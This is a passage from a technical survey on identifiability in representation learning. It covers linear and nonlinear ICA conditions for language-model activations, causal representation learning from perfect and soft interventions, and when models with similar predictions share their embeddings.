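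### What could play the part of u in a language model?

In a language model, x would be the activation vector at some layer, z the concepts behind the text, and u a label attached to the text. How often and how strongly the concepts occur must vary with the label. The concepts must be independent of each other among texts with the same label, and the map from concepts to activations must be the same for every label.

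Token position has thousands of values, but the 500th token of a document is probably much like the 501st, so most changes from one position to the next would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. If the network also encodes position in its activations, the analyst has to treat position as another latent variable. Otherwise, the mixing function will differ between positions.

Language changes many concepts at once, but there are too few languages to satisfy the condition for a large number of latent variables. With k = 2, a hundred languages could satisfy it for at most 49 latent variables, since 50 would require 101 languages.

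Document type would have enough values if each website counted as its own type, but the concepts are unlikely to be independent within a type. In court opinions, for instance, a mention of an appeal makes the word "affirmed" more likely to follow.

The theorem requires the concepts to vary while the map from concepts to activations stays fixed. Running the same texts through two training checkpoints, which are versions of a network saved at different stages of training, does the opposite, because the map changes while the distribution of concepts stays the same.

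The proof suggests a way to test the variability condition, even though L contains the weights of latent variables that nobody has seen. If the model is correct, the differences in log density between labels are linear combinations of the nk statistics, apart from constants. The number of linearly independent differences is therefore the rank of L. A researcher could train a classifier to recognise a text's language from its activations and count the linearly independent functions among the log-odds, ignoring constants. If there were 60 and k = 2, the condition could hold for at most 30 latent variables.

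This test would be difficult with finite data, since weak differences look like noise. It also assumes that the concepts are independent given the label and that the mixing function is shared. For text, the independence assumption is the more doubtful of the two.

### Links between concepts across tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, drop the assumption that concepts are independent and model the links between them instead. At token t, the activations are xₜ = Azₜ, and the concepts follow

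zₜ = Mzₜ + Σ_τ B_τ zₜ₋τ + εₜ.

The matrices B_τ describe how concepts τ tokens earlier influence the current ones. M describes influences between concepts at the same token, which must not form a loop, and εₜ is noise.

The main theorem requires the noise terms to be independent of each other and across tokens, with at most one Gaussian. The influence of the past must fade over time. There can be no more concepts than activations, A must preserve all information about the concepts, and the matrix for the longest lag must be invertible.

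The covariances between activations at different lags then determine how well earlier activations predict the present ones. The part they cannot predict is A(I − M)⁻¹εₜ, where I is the identity matrix. This is a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian variables, so the argument behind linear ICA recovers the noise terms up to order and sign. But the data do not determine how to divide the product A(I − M)⁻¹ between A and M, so the concepts themselves are known only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix.

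A small example shows why. Let z₁ stand for a month and z₂ for a full date, with z₂ equal to 0.2z₁ plus noise and influences from earlier tokens. Define y₂ = z₂ − 0.2z₁ and use z₁ and y₂ as the concepts instead. These have no link within a token. If a₁ and a₂ are the activation directions for z₁ and z₂, then

a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ = (a₁ + 0.2a₂)z₁ + a₂y₂.

The activations are identical, but the second concept is different and the month has a new direction.

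In a corollary, Song and colleagues claim that looking for a sparse M recovers the hidden variables up to permutation and scaling, provided that every column of M is either empty or has a nonzero entry in a row where all the other columns have zeros. The month-and-date example is a counterexample. Its M has a single link and meets the condition, but the rival's M has no links, so a search for the sparsest M would choose the rival. In practice, Song and colleagues also penalise links between tokens, which can exclude the rival if rewriting the model in terms of y₂ adds enough such links.

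Variability does not solve the problem either. In a September 2025 version of the paper, Song and colleagues claimed recovery up to permutation and scaling under a condition similar to the iVAE's. In the conference version, they explain that this condition cannot hold once the linear model contains a link within a token. The condition requires a matrix with rank equal to the number of concepts plus the number of linked pairs. But the past affects the relevant derivatives through only one quantity per noise term, so the rank can never exceed the number of concepts.

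The simulations are hard to interpret for a related reason. In tests with 128 to 1,024 variables, the method's estimates had a mean correlation of about 0.9 with the true variables, while an earlier method ran out of memory above 200 variables. But a score of 0.9 does little to distinguish the right concepts from rivals like y₂. Each variable after the first included half of the one before it, and subtracting that half gives such a rival. If the remaining parts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, most of these rivals have a correlation of about √0.75, or 0.87, with the true variables.

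The method recovered both M and B in a three-variable test, which is better evidence. However, two of the variables carried over to the next step at full strength, and the theorem requires influence to fade.

Song and colleagues then trained the model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They found a link from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that tend to follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81, and a weak link within a single token from months to full dates, with a coefficient of 0.02.

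They also compared legal documents that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED" with text without this pattern. The coefficient for the expected link was 19.95 times the standard deviation of all the coefficients, against 0.54 for a standard SAE followed by a regression. In emails, the figures were 2.66 and 0.74. Some of this advantage may come from the sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and so reduces the standard deviation.

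The theorem allows at most 768 features for a layer with 768 activations, so it does not cover the main examples from Pythia, which use 3,072. Song and colleagues also tried 768 features, but training was more stable with the larger numbers. Even a correctly recovered link from "appeals" to "affirmed" could reflect how judges write, without the network using one concept to compute the other. In *Understanding Language Models 2* (2026), Song recommends checking that features recur across training runs before estimating the links between them, and then testing the features and the links by intervening on the model.

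## What do interventions on hidden variables identify?

In the radio programme described earlier, a device turns the music down whenever the presenter speaks. Let s and m be the levels of speech and music, each measured from its average, with m = ε − s, where ε is noise independent of s. An analyst who sees only mixtures of s and m can always explain them with the independent variables s and ε instead, because the mixing function can compute m from s and ε. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that every causal model has a rival like this, which replaces each variable with its noise term and has no arrows.

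The difference appears when someone intervenes on the system. If an engineer disconnects the device, m stops depending on s. In the rival description, the same act makes ε start to depend on s, which is odd because disconnecting something usually removes a dependence.

Causal representation learning, as Schölkopf and colleagues described it in 2021, tries to recover s, m and the arrow between them. The analyst has several data sets, called environments. One usually comes from the undisturbed system, and the others from the same system after interventions on the hidden variables. The mixing function is the same in every environment. The analyst often doesn't know which variables an intervention targets, and never sees the same moment of the programme both with and without the intervention.

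### Perfect and soft interventions

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) distinguish interventions by how much of the original mechanism remains. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes but may leave it random, as when an assistant who can't hear the presenter sets the music level. Do-interventions, the hard interventions described earlier, are perfect interventions that hold the variable constant. If the engineer halves the device's sensitivity, that is a soft intervention, and the mechanism becomes m = −0.5s + ε.

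### The rank-one signature

Squires and colleagues assume a linear model. Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise, so Bz = ε, where z is the vector of hidden variables and the noise terms in ε have variance one. Row i of B has nonzero entries only for variable i and its parents. The observed variables are x = Gz. For simplicity, let there be as many observed variables as hidden ones, and let the unmixing matrix H be the inverse of G. Then zᵢ = hᵢx, where hᵢ is row i of H.

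Since BHx = ε has the identity matrix as its covariance, the precision matrix of x, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix, is

Θ = (BH)ᵀ(BH) = Σᵢ rᵢᵀrᵢ,

where rᵢ is row i of BH. An intervention on variable i changes only that row, so every other term cancels when the analyst subtracts the old precision matrix from the new one:

Θ′ − Θ = r′ᵢᵀr′ᵢ − rᵢᵀrᵢ.

A source variable has no parents, so both r′ᵢ and rᵢ are multiples of hᵢ. The difference is then a multiple of the rank-one matrix hᵢᵀhᵢ, which determines hᵢ up to scale. If the variable has parents, r′ᵢ and rᵢ generally point in different directions and the difference has rank two.

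An example from Squires and colleagues fits the radio programme. Let s and ε have variance 1, and let the analyst see two meter readings, x₁ = 2s − 2m and x₂ = −s + 2m. Their covariance matrix has the rows (20, −16) and (−16, 13), and its inverse, the precision matrix, has the rows (3.25, 4) and (4, 5). Suppose the presenter then speaks more evenly, which reduces the variance of s to 1/4. The precision matrix becomes (6.25, 7) and (7, 8), so both rows of the difference are (3, 3). This difference is 3 times the product of the column (1, 1) and the row (1, 1). Speech must therefore be proportional to x₁ + x₂, which equals s.

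This intervention does not determine what the music is, because the rival variables s and ε also fit both data sets, with x₁ = 4s − 2ε and x₂ = −3s + 2ε.

Suppose the engineer also intervenes perfectly on the music, giving it independent noise with variance 1/4. The precision matrix is now (2, 3) and (3, 5). It differs from the original by (−1.25, −1) and (−1, 0), which has rank two, so the new target has a parent. Because the intervention made the music independent of the speech, the analyst can look for the combination of readings uncorrelated with x₁ + x₂ in the new data, which is x₁ + 2x₂, or 2m. In the undisturbed data, the same search would have found 3x₁ + 4x₂, which equals 2(s + m), or 2ε. Once s and m are known, regressing m on s in the undisturbed data recovers the influence of −1.

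With more variables, the analyst finds the sources first and then works down the graph. At each step, the analyst disregards the directions already found, and any variable whose parents have all been found contributes exactly one new direction. Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention on each of d hidden variables is enough to recover the variables and the graph up to permutation and scaling. Fewer than d interventions are not enough in the worst case, as the ambiguity over the music illustrates. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) uses statistics beyond covariances to prove that the same count holds when there are more hidden variables than observed ones.

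### Why soft interventions leave blends

Suppose the engineer only halves the device's sensitivity. Let m′ = m + 0.3s be a false music variable. In the undisturbed data m′ = −0.7s + ε, and after the intervention m′ = −0.2s + ε. This is also consistent with a soft intervention on a variable that speech influences, and the mixing function can undo the addition of 0.3s, so the data cannot distinguish m from m′. A perfect intervention would have ruled out m′, because m′ would still have contained 0.3s after the intervention removed speech's effect on m.

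Blending can also hide arrows. For example, the recording might include a studio audience whose chatter a grows with the music m and is also directly affected by the speech s. If all the relations are linear and the interventions are soft, suitable blends of m and a with their causes can cancel the direct arrow from s to a in every data set. The analyst then learns only which variables are ancestors of which. Squires and colleagues show that any method would face the same limit under these conditions.

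An intervention that changes only the noise is even less informative. If the engineer makes ε more variable but leaves the device alone, s and ε remain independent, and the rival without arrows fits all the data. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* that any causal graph is compatible with the data if all the interventions are of this type.

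Nonlinear mechanisms can help, because a linear blend generally can't cancel a nonlinear influence. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) shows that one soft intervention per variable is enough to recover the whole graph if the mixing is linear and the mechanisms are sufficiently nonlinear. Each variable may still be blended with its "surrounding parents", which are parents that are also parents of all its children. If speech (s) affects the chatter (a) only through the music (m), m can't be blended with s, because a would then need a new arrow from s. But a has no children, so all its parents are surrounding parents, and a may still be blended with m.

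### What replaces linear mixing

The rank-one derivation requires x to be a linear function of the hidden variables. Later theorems weaken this requirement, but each adds a different one.

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, allow polynomial mixing and make almost no assumptions about how the hidden variables are distributed or connected. They fit an autoencoder whose decoder is a polynomial of the same degree as the true mixing function. For example, with one hidden variable and degree two, the recovered variable ẑ and its square must both be polynomials of degree at most two in the true z. If ẑ contained z², its square would contain z⁴, so ẑ can only be a multiple of z plus a constant. In general, the recovered variables are linear combinations of the true ones plus constants. A do-intervention that fixes some zᵢ then separates it from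 the others. The analyst requires one recovered variable to stay constant across the data set in which zᵢ was fixed. It would vary if it included any other hidden variable, so it depends only on zᵢ.

Buchholz and colleagues allow any smooth mixing function that never sends two latent values to the same observation, but they require a linear Gaussian causal model. They compare log densities, as in the iVAE proof. The term for how the mixing function stretches volume cancels, and if the means stay at zero,

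log p′(x) − log p(x) = c − ½ zᵀ(Θ′ − Θ)z,

where c is a constant and the precision matrices are now those of the hidden variables. For an intervention on a source, only one entry of Θ′ − Θ is nonzero, so the left side depends on that variable alone. Working through the graph from there, Buchholz and colleagues show that any rival differs from the truth by at most a linear map, and the linear argument completes the proof. Their theorem excludes do-interventions, which are exactly what Ahuja and colleagues use. They also show that it fails if the noise may have any distribution.

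Von Kügelgen and colleagues make no such assumption about either the mixing function or the causal model, and use two different perfect interventions on each variable. The analyst must know which data sets form a pair, though not which variable a pair targets. Within a pair, the latent densities have the same factors except for the target's own mechanism, so dividing one observed density by the other leaves

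p′(x) / p″(x) = p′ᵢ(vᵢ) / p″ᵢ(vᵢ),

a function of the target vᵢ alone. In a rival model, the same ratio must be a function of a single variable too. If the ratio always rises or always falls with vᵢ, then vᵢ must be an invertible function of that one rival variable. Comparing a single intervention with the undisturbed data would not work so neatly, because the undisturbed mechanism also contains the target's parents.

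Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two hidden variables can be identified from undisturbed data and one perfect intervention on each variable, provided the mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. Their theorem does not cover three variables, but in an experiment with three, one intervention on each also led to approximate recovery.

Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, introduced a different way to use such comparisons, at first for linear mixing. The score is the gradient of the log density, with one coordinate for each variable. An intervention changes only the coordinates of its target and the target's parents, and the scores under two perfect interventions on the same variable differ only in that variable's coordinate. The analyst can therefore search for the encoder under which the fewest coordinates change.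 For centred Gaussian variables with precision matrix Θ, the score is −Θz, so a rank-one change in Θ is a special case. The 2024 paper extends this approach to general mixing, and the analyst doesn't need to know which data sets form pairs. It also drops the faithfulness assumption that separate causal influences never cancel exactly.

| Theorem | Mixing | Hidden variables | Interventions on each variable | Ambiguity left |
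|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear model | One perfect | Permutation and scaling |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear model | One soft | Graph known only up to ancestors |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Any causal model | One perfect | Permutation and scaling |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Almost any distribution | One do-intervention | Permutation, scaling and shifts |
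| Buchholz and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear Gaussian model | One perfect | Permutation and scaling |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear Gaussian model | One soft, not noise alone | Graph known only up to ancestors |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear | Any causal model | Two perfect, in known pairs | Permutation and an invertible function of each variable |
| Varici and colleagues | Nonlinear | Any causal model | Two perfect, pairs unknown | Permutation and an invertible function of each variable |

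When the mixing and mechanisms are unrestricted, an analyst can at best recover an unknown function of each hidden variable from interventional data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this by showing that every intervention on the true variables has an equally sparse counterpart on the transformed ones. The analyst therefore can't predict how far an intervention will move a variable in its original units, but can still compare the strengths of causal influences, because one information-theoretic measure of the strength of each causal arrow is the same for all equivalent solutions.

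### Fewer and weaker interventions

Most of these theorems require interventions that each target a single variable, which is hard to achieve in real experiments. Real interventions can also be soft, meaning that they change a variable without cutting it off from its causes, as RNA interference usually does when it weakens a gene's activity. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore allow soft interventions with several unknown targets. They still recover the full graph, and each variable up to a function of itself and its surrounding parents.

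In this model, each hidden variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. A variable zᵢ without children appears in the log density only through the square of its noise term, zᵢ − fᵢ(parents). Differentiating twice with respect to zᵢ gives a constant, so a further derivative with respect to any variable is zero. These zero third derivatives identify zᵢ as the end of a causal chain, whereas second derivatives alone can't generally show the direction of an arrow. The analyst then removes zᵢ and repeats the step.

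One condition requires at least 2n + e + 1 environments, where n is the number of hidden variables and e is the number of pairs of these variables that remain dependent given all the others. For the chain from speech to music to chatter, this means at least nine environments, and the condition on third derivatives requires more. In the linear case, three perfect interventions and the undisturbed data would be enough.

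Interventions with several targets can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) used do-interventions on several variables at once. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show that in the linear case, the number of interventions need only grow with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables, even if the targets are unknown.

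One intervention may change a source and several other variables together, so the rank-one signature is no longer available. Lee and colleagues use intersections instead. Their interventions hold the targets constant, which removes the targets' columns of the mixing matrix from the data. If speech varies in several environments and every other variable is constant in at least one of them, the only direction common to all those environments is the one for speech.

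For this to work for every variable, each pair of variables needs one environment that targets the first but not the second and another that does the reverse. Ten well-chosen sets of targets are enough for up to 252 variables, while single-target interventions would need 252 environments. Lee and colleagues also need data without interventions at two noise settings, with the noise variance of each variable changing by a different factor. Using fewer environments therefore depends on strong interventions and a second kind of variation, which soft interventions like those Ng and colleagues consider would not supply.

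The changes need not come from a deliberate experiment. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a recent theorem for linear Gaussian variables whose causal coefficients and noise vary with an observed context. The variables can be recovered up to permutation and scaling if the contexts are varied enough and the causal influences vanish in one reference context. That context has much the same effect as a perfect intervention on every variable at once.

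According to *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023), an analyst who wants only the graph may not need to recover the variables' distributions. Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that two suitable extra environments can be enough to identify a graph of any size if the causal variables are observed directly.

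### How the methods fare in practice

Some methods still work when one of their assumptions is violated. The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues requires at least as many observed variables as there are terms in the polynomial that generates them, which is 286 for ten hidden variables and degree three. Their experiment with those settings used only 200, but the mean correlation with the true variables was still at least 97%. When they replaced the polynomial with rendered images of two balls, the correlation was only between 33% and 43% with one do-intervention per hidden variable. Fixing each variable at five different values raised it to between 77% and 88%, and using nine values instead of five made little difference.

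Some methods fail even when the assumptions hold. Buchholz and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish samples collected under an intervention from samples collected without one, with a final layer designed to match their formula for the log densities. In simulations with five hidden variables and 100 observed ones, the network reached a mean correlation of 0.99 under nonlinear mixing, compared with 0.18 for the linear method of Squires and colleagues. But in a test with linear mixing, where the interventions changed the variances but not the means, the same approach scored 0.05. A version with a linear encoder scored 0.90 on those data. The variables were identifiable in both cases, and Buchholz and colleagues attribute the failure to an objective that is hard to optimise without shifts in the mean.

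The required sample sizes can also be large. Squires and colleagues built a simulation from gene-expression data with ten interventions, and because the causal effects were weak, they ran tests with between one million and 100 million samples.

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested the method of Buchholz and colleagues on a physical device, a tunnel with red, green and blue lights at one end, two rotating polarisers and a camera. The five hidden variables were the brightness of each colour and the angles of the two polarisers. Gamella and colleagues drew these settings from a linear Gaussian causal model, shifted the mean of one at a time, and collected 60,000 images. An ordinary supervised model could recover the settings from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

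The causal method reached a mean correlation of 0.285 with the true settings, and five training runs returned very different graphs. On images from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel, it reached 0.891. Gamella and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. The theorem allows noise that is independent of the hidden variables and added to the observations, but in the tunnel the strength of the noise depends on the polarisers. Noise also makes it harder to detect an intervention from a finite number of images, so the result could reflect a violated assumption, poor estimation or both. Gamella and colleagues also tested one method that uses several simultaneous views of the system and one that uses sequences over time, and neither recovered the settings consistently.

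## Do language models that predict alike have the same representations?

The methods so far try to recover variables that generated the data. Similar mathematics applies to the vector of activations from which a language model predicts the next token. Researchers can read this vector in any network they have, but it is an open question whether a second network that makes the same predictions must also have the same vectors. If so, what a researcher learns from the first network's vectors should hold for the second.

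### From equal predictions to a linear map

Let x be the text so far. Just before its last linear layer, the model computes a vector f(x), the embedding of the text. The last layer contains a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each token y in the vocabulary. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_w exp(f(x)·g(w)),

where w runs over the vocabulary. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, or logit, and this formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

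*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that two models of this form that make the same predictions for every text have the same embeddings up to an invertible matrix, provided the tokens are diverse enough. The proof resembles the one for the iVAE, with tokens in place of the values of u.

Choose one token, y₀, as a pivot and compare the others with it. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

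log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the log-odds of y against the pivot. A second model with the same predictions has the same log-odds. If its embeddings and unembeddings are f′ and g′, then

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Suppose both embeddings have d coordinates. Write this equation for d different tokens, and let L be the matrix whose columns are the d differences g(y) − g(y₀), with L′ as its counterpart in the second model. The d equations become

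Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x),

and if L is invertible, the solution is

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for every text. It is invertible if the embeddings f(x) span all d dimensions, because a matrix of lower rank could not produce them all. The unembedding differences of the two models are then related by (Aᵀ)⁻¹, which cancels the effect of A in every dot product.

The diversity condition requires both the embeddings and the unembedding differences to span the whole space. For the differences to do so, the vocabulary must have at least d + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 easily meets this minimum, with d = 768 and about 50,000 tokens. Roeder and colleagues add that if the unembeddings start from random values, subtracting one of them from d others gives linearly independent differences with probability one.

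### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "sun", "rain" and "snow", and the embeddings have two coordinates. In the first model, the unembeddings are (0, 0) for "sun", (1, 0) for "rain" and (0, 1) for "snow". With "sun" as the pivot, L is the identity matrix. A text with the embedding (2, 1) has scores of 0, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of about 9%, 67% and 24%.

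The second model has (0, 0) for "sun", (1, 1) for "rain" and (0, 1) for "snow". To get the same scores, it must give the text the embedding (1, 1). In general, if the first model's embedding is (a, b), the second model's is (a − b, b).

The first coordinate is the log-odds of rain against sun in the first model, but of rain against snow in the second. Angles can also differ. Two texts with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles in the first model, but in the second their embeddings are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are 135 degrees apart. The predictions therefore do not determine cosine similarity, a common measure of how similarly a model represents two texts.

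In a counterexample from *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025), the unembeddings are instead (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences from the pivot are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which span only one dimension, so the diversity condition fails. The first coordinate of the embedding adds the same amount to all three scores, and the softmax cancels it. A second model could change that coordinate in any way, such as by adding a wave to it, and still make exactly the same predictions. With the wave added, no linear map would connect the two sets of embeddings.

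### Other models of the same form

The proof doesn't depend on x being text or y being a word, so it also applies to many other systems. In an image classifier, f is the network up to its last layer, and g(y) is the column of final weights for class y. The diversity condition is harder to meet here, since a classifier with ten classes can satisfy it only if f(x) has at most nine coordinates.

Roeder and colleagues also include BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, and contrastive predictive coding, in which a network is given one part of an image and picks the matching part from a set of candidates. In the contrastive case, g is a neural network that encodes each candidate, and the candidates replace the vocabulary. Some metric learning methods, which train a network to place similar items close together, have the same form.

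To test the theorem, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of one model's coordinates that correlate best with linear combinations of the other's. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the two. In contrastive models of small photographs, the average correlation rose during training, with more data, and with wider networks. They also compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers correlated much more strongly across models than any of three earlier layers did, as the theorem would suggest, although models of different sizes differ in their predictions and in their number of coordinates.

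Two models that differ only in their training run match the theorem's setting more closely. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compared two such runs of Pythia-160M, measuring the average distance between matching embeddings as a share of their overall spread. The distance was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rigid map (mainly a rotation) and 0.131 after the best linear map. A linear map therefore aligned the runs better than a reordering did, but a clear difference remained.

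### When some coordinates do not matter

Marconato and colleagues removed the diversity condition and the requirement that the two models have the same number of coordinates. Their analysis depends on what they call effective complexity, the number of dimensions that contribute to the dot products f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

This number is also the rank of a table with a row for every text, a column for every token except the pivot, and the log-odds as entries. The table depends only on the predictions, so two models that predict alike have the same effective complexity. In the last weather example, the effective complexity is 1 because the log-odds of snow against sun are always the negative of the log-odds of rain against sun.

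If a model satisfies the diversity condition, its effective complexity equals its number of dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 and the largest has 1,600, so the two could not make identical predictions if both satisfied the condition. Their predictions could match exactly only if many of the larger model's dimensions had no effect on its predictions.

In general, embeddings and unembeddings each have an effective part, which enters the dot products, and a remainder, which does not. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when matching invertible linear maps connect the effective parts of their embeddings and the effective parts of their unembeddings. They call this relation extended linear equivalence. The remainders may differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

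### Properties that all equivalent models share

Many findings about language models concern linear structure. For example, a linear probe predicts a property of a text from a weighted sum of the model's activations on it. Marconato and colleagues consider the case where the property is the model's own answer to a question about the text. The question "Is the text written in English?" can be appended to a text s, and the answer measured by the log-odds of "yes" against "no" as the next token. If these log-odds equal w·f(s) + b for every text s, where f(s) is the embedding of s without the question, then a linear probe can compute them from f(s).

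If a second model makes the same predictions and f = Af′, then

w·f(s) + b = (Aᵀw)·f′(s) + b.

The second model gives the same answers, and a probe with weights Aᵀw can read them from its embeddings. The same argument applies in reverse, so either all the equivalent models have this property or none does. When the diversity condition fails, the result still holds if the property involves only the effective parts. A probe that used the remainder could work in one model and fail in another.

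Parallel directions behave in much the same way. The difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is often roughly parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the effective part, the two are exactly parallel if and only if there is a nonzero number β such that

log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β · log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)]

for every text s. This is a condition on predictions alone, which is why equivalent models must share it. It also has nothing to do with meaning as such: four strings of random characters would have parallel differences if their probabilities happened to follow the same pattern.

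The theorem does not guarantee parallelism outside the effective part of the vectors, yet researchers often see it in plots of the complete vectors. Such plots show the few directions in which the vectors vary most. If the remainders outside the effective part were large and irregular, they would dominate the plots and hide the pattern, so Marconato and colleagues infer that they are small in practice. This might be because the diversity condition holds for these models, or because the architecture and training favour some of the equivalent solutions over others. The theorem does not explain why linear structure arises, since it is as consistent with none of the equivalent models having that structure as with all of them having it.

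### When predictions are close but not equal

Two trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Even with unlimited data, a model with a fixed number of coordinates may be unable to match the true distribution of text. A softmax also gives every token a positive probability, even though some sequences never occur. For the theorem to be useful in practice, models with nearly equal predictions should have embeddings that are approximately related by a linear map.

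Whether language models with nearly equal predictions have the same representations depends on what "nearly equal" means. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text, it averages the log ratio of the two models' next-token probabilities, weighting each token by its probability in the first model. Training a model to predict the next token amounts to reducing the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's.

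Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models with a small KL divergence between their predictions can still have dissimilar representations. In the first model they construct, the unembeddings all have the same length, ρ, and point in different directions. Each text's embedding is closest in direction to the unembedding of the token the model predicts. The second model assigns the same directions to different tokens. Each embedding moves with its predicted token's unembedding, so its length and its angle to that unembedding stay the same.

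Both models therefore predict the same token for every text, but they differ in which tokens come second and third. As ρ grows, the predicted token takes almost all the probability and the KL divergence between the models approaches zero. The embeddings do not change with ρ, and for a suitable reassignment no linear map connects the two models' embeddings. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

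A small KL divergence between two models doesn't guarantee that their representations are similar, because the proof of linear identifiability uses log-odds, and the KL divergence depends very little on the log-odds of improbable tokens. Suppose two models agree that a sentence ends in "Paris", but one gives "banana" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. This adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence, although the log-odds of "banana" against "Paris" differ by almost 7. Language models give most tokens very small probabilities in most contexts, so two models can differ in this way on many tokens.

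Nielsen and colleagues found a similar reshuffling in image classifiers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot them. Each class formed a cluster, and the clusters lay around a centre. In one run the trucks were between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they were between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55.

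This is good evidence that equal performance does not imply equal representations. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between these two models was about 1.1, more than in the simulation at ρ = 3. Having only two coordinates for ten classes also forces the clusters into a circular order that a larger space would not impose.

### Distances that do control the embeddings

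If log-odds determine the embeddings, a suitable distance should compare log-probabilities without discounting improbable labels. Nielsen and colleagues constructed the log-likelihood variance distance to do this. For each label, it rescales the log-probabilities in each model, takes the difference between the models, and measures how much this difference varies across inputs. It does the same for each input across labels, then takes the largest value. Two further terms, with a small weight, compare the models' scales.

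If this distance is at most ε and the embeddings have d coordinates, the dissimilarity of the two representations is at most 2dε. Dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d). This threshold is 0.25 for two coordinates, but about 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55, so the bound was uninformative even for them.

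The distance was still informative in small experiments. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane, and kept those with accuracy above 90%. In the wider networks, both the distance between predictions and the dissimilarity of the representations were smaller on average and varied less between pairs of networks. This fits Roeder and colleagues' earlier result for contrastive models, but neither experiment shows how far the trend continues in large language models.

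A simpler distance followed in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. For each text, subtract the average logit from all the logits, so that they add up to zero. The squared logit distance D² is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' logits, averaged over texts. The average canonical correlation between the embeddings is then at least

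1 − D²/(dμ),

where μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. If some direction in the embedding space barely affects the logits, μ is small. The embeddings could then differ a lot in that direction without adding much to D², so the guarantee is weak.

The KL divergence also limits D² if neither model gives any token a probability below some τ greater than zero. D² is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. The KL divergence would have to be extremely small for the bound to usefully constrain the embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ cannot be improved by more than logarithmic terms. A similar but weaker bound holds when only one model keeps its probabilities above τ.

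They then tested the two distances in distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". The teacher had learned to recognise 33 classes and 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest, in images of birds, and a linear probe could read the attributes from its embeddings. Students that minimised the KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on the classes, but probes on their embeddings identified the attributes only slightly more often than chance, which is about 3%. Probes did much better on students that minimised a version of the logit distance, coming within 17 percentage points of the accuracy on the teacher.

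On a set of photographs in 100 classes, the average canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.52 for KL students and about 0.77 for the others, although their accuracy was almost the same. On the birds and on a synthetic data set, however, the students trained on logits also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the KL students did, so part of their advantage there may come from easier optimisation. The comparison still shows that a student can match its teacher's labels but lose the linear structure that a researcher had found in the teacher.

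### Individual directions

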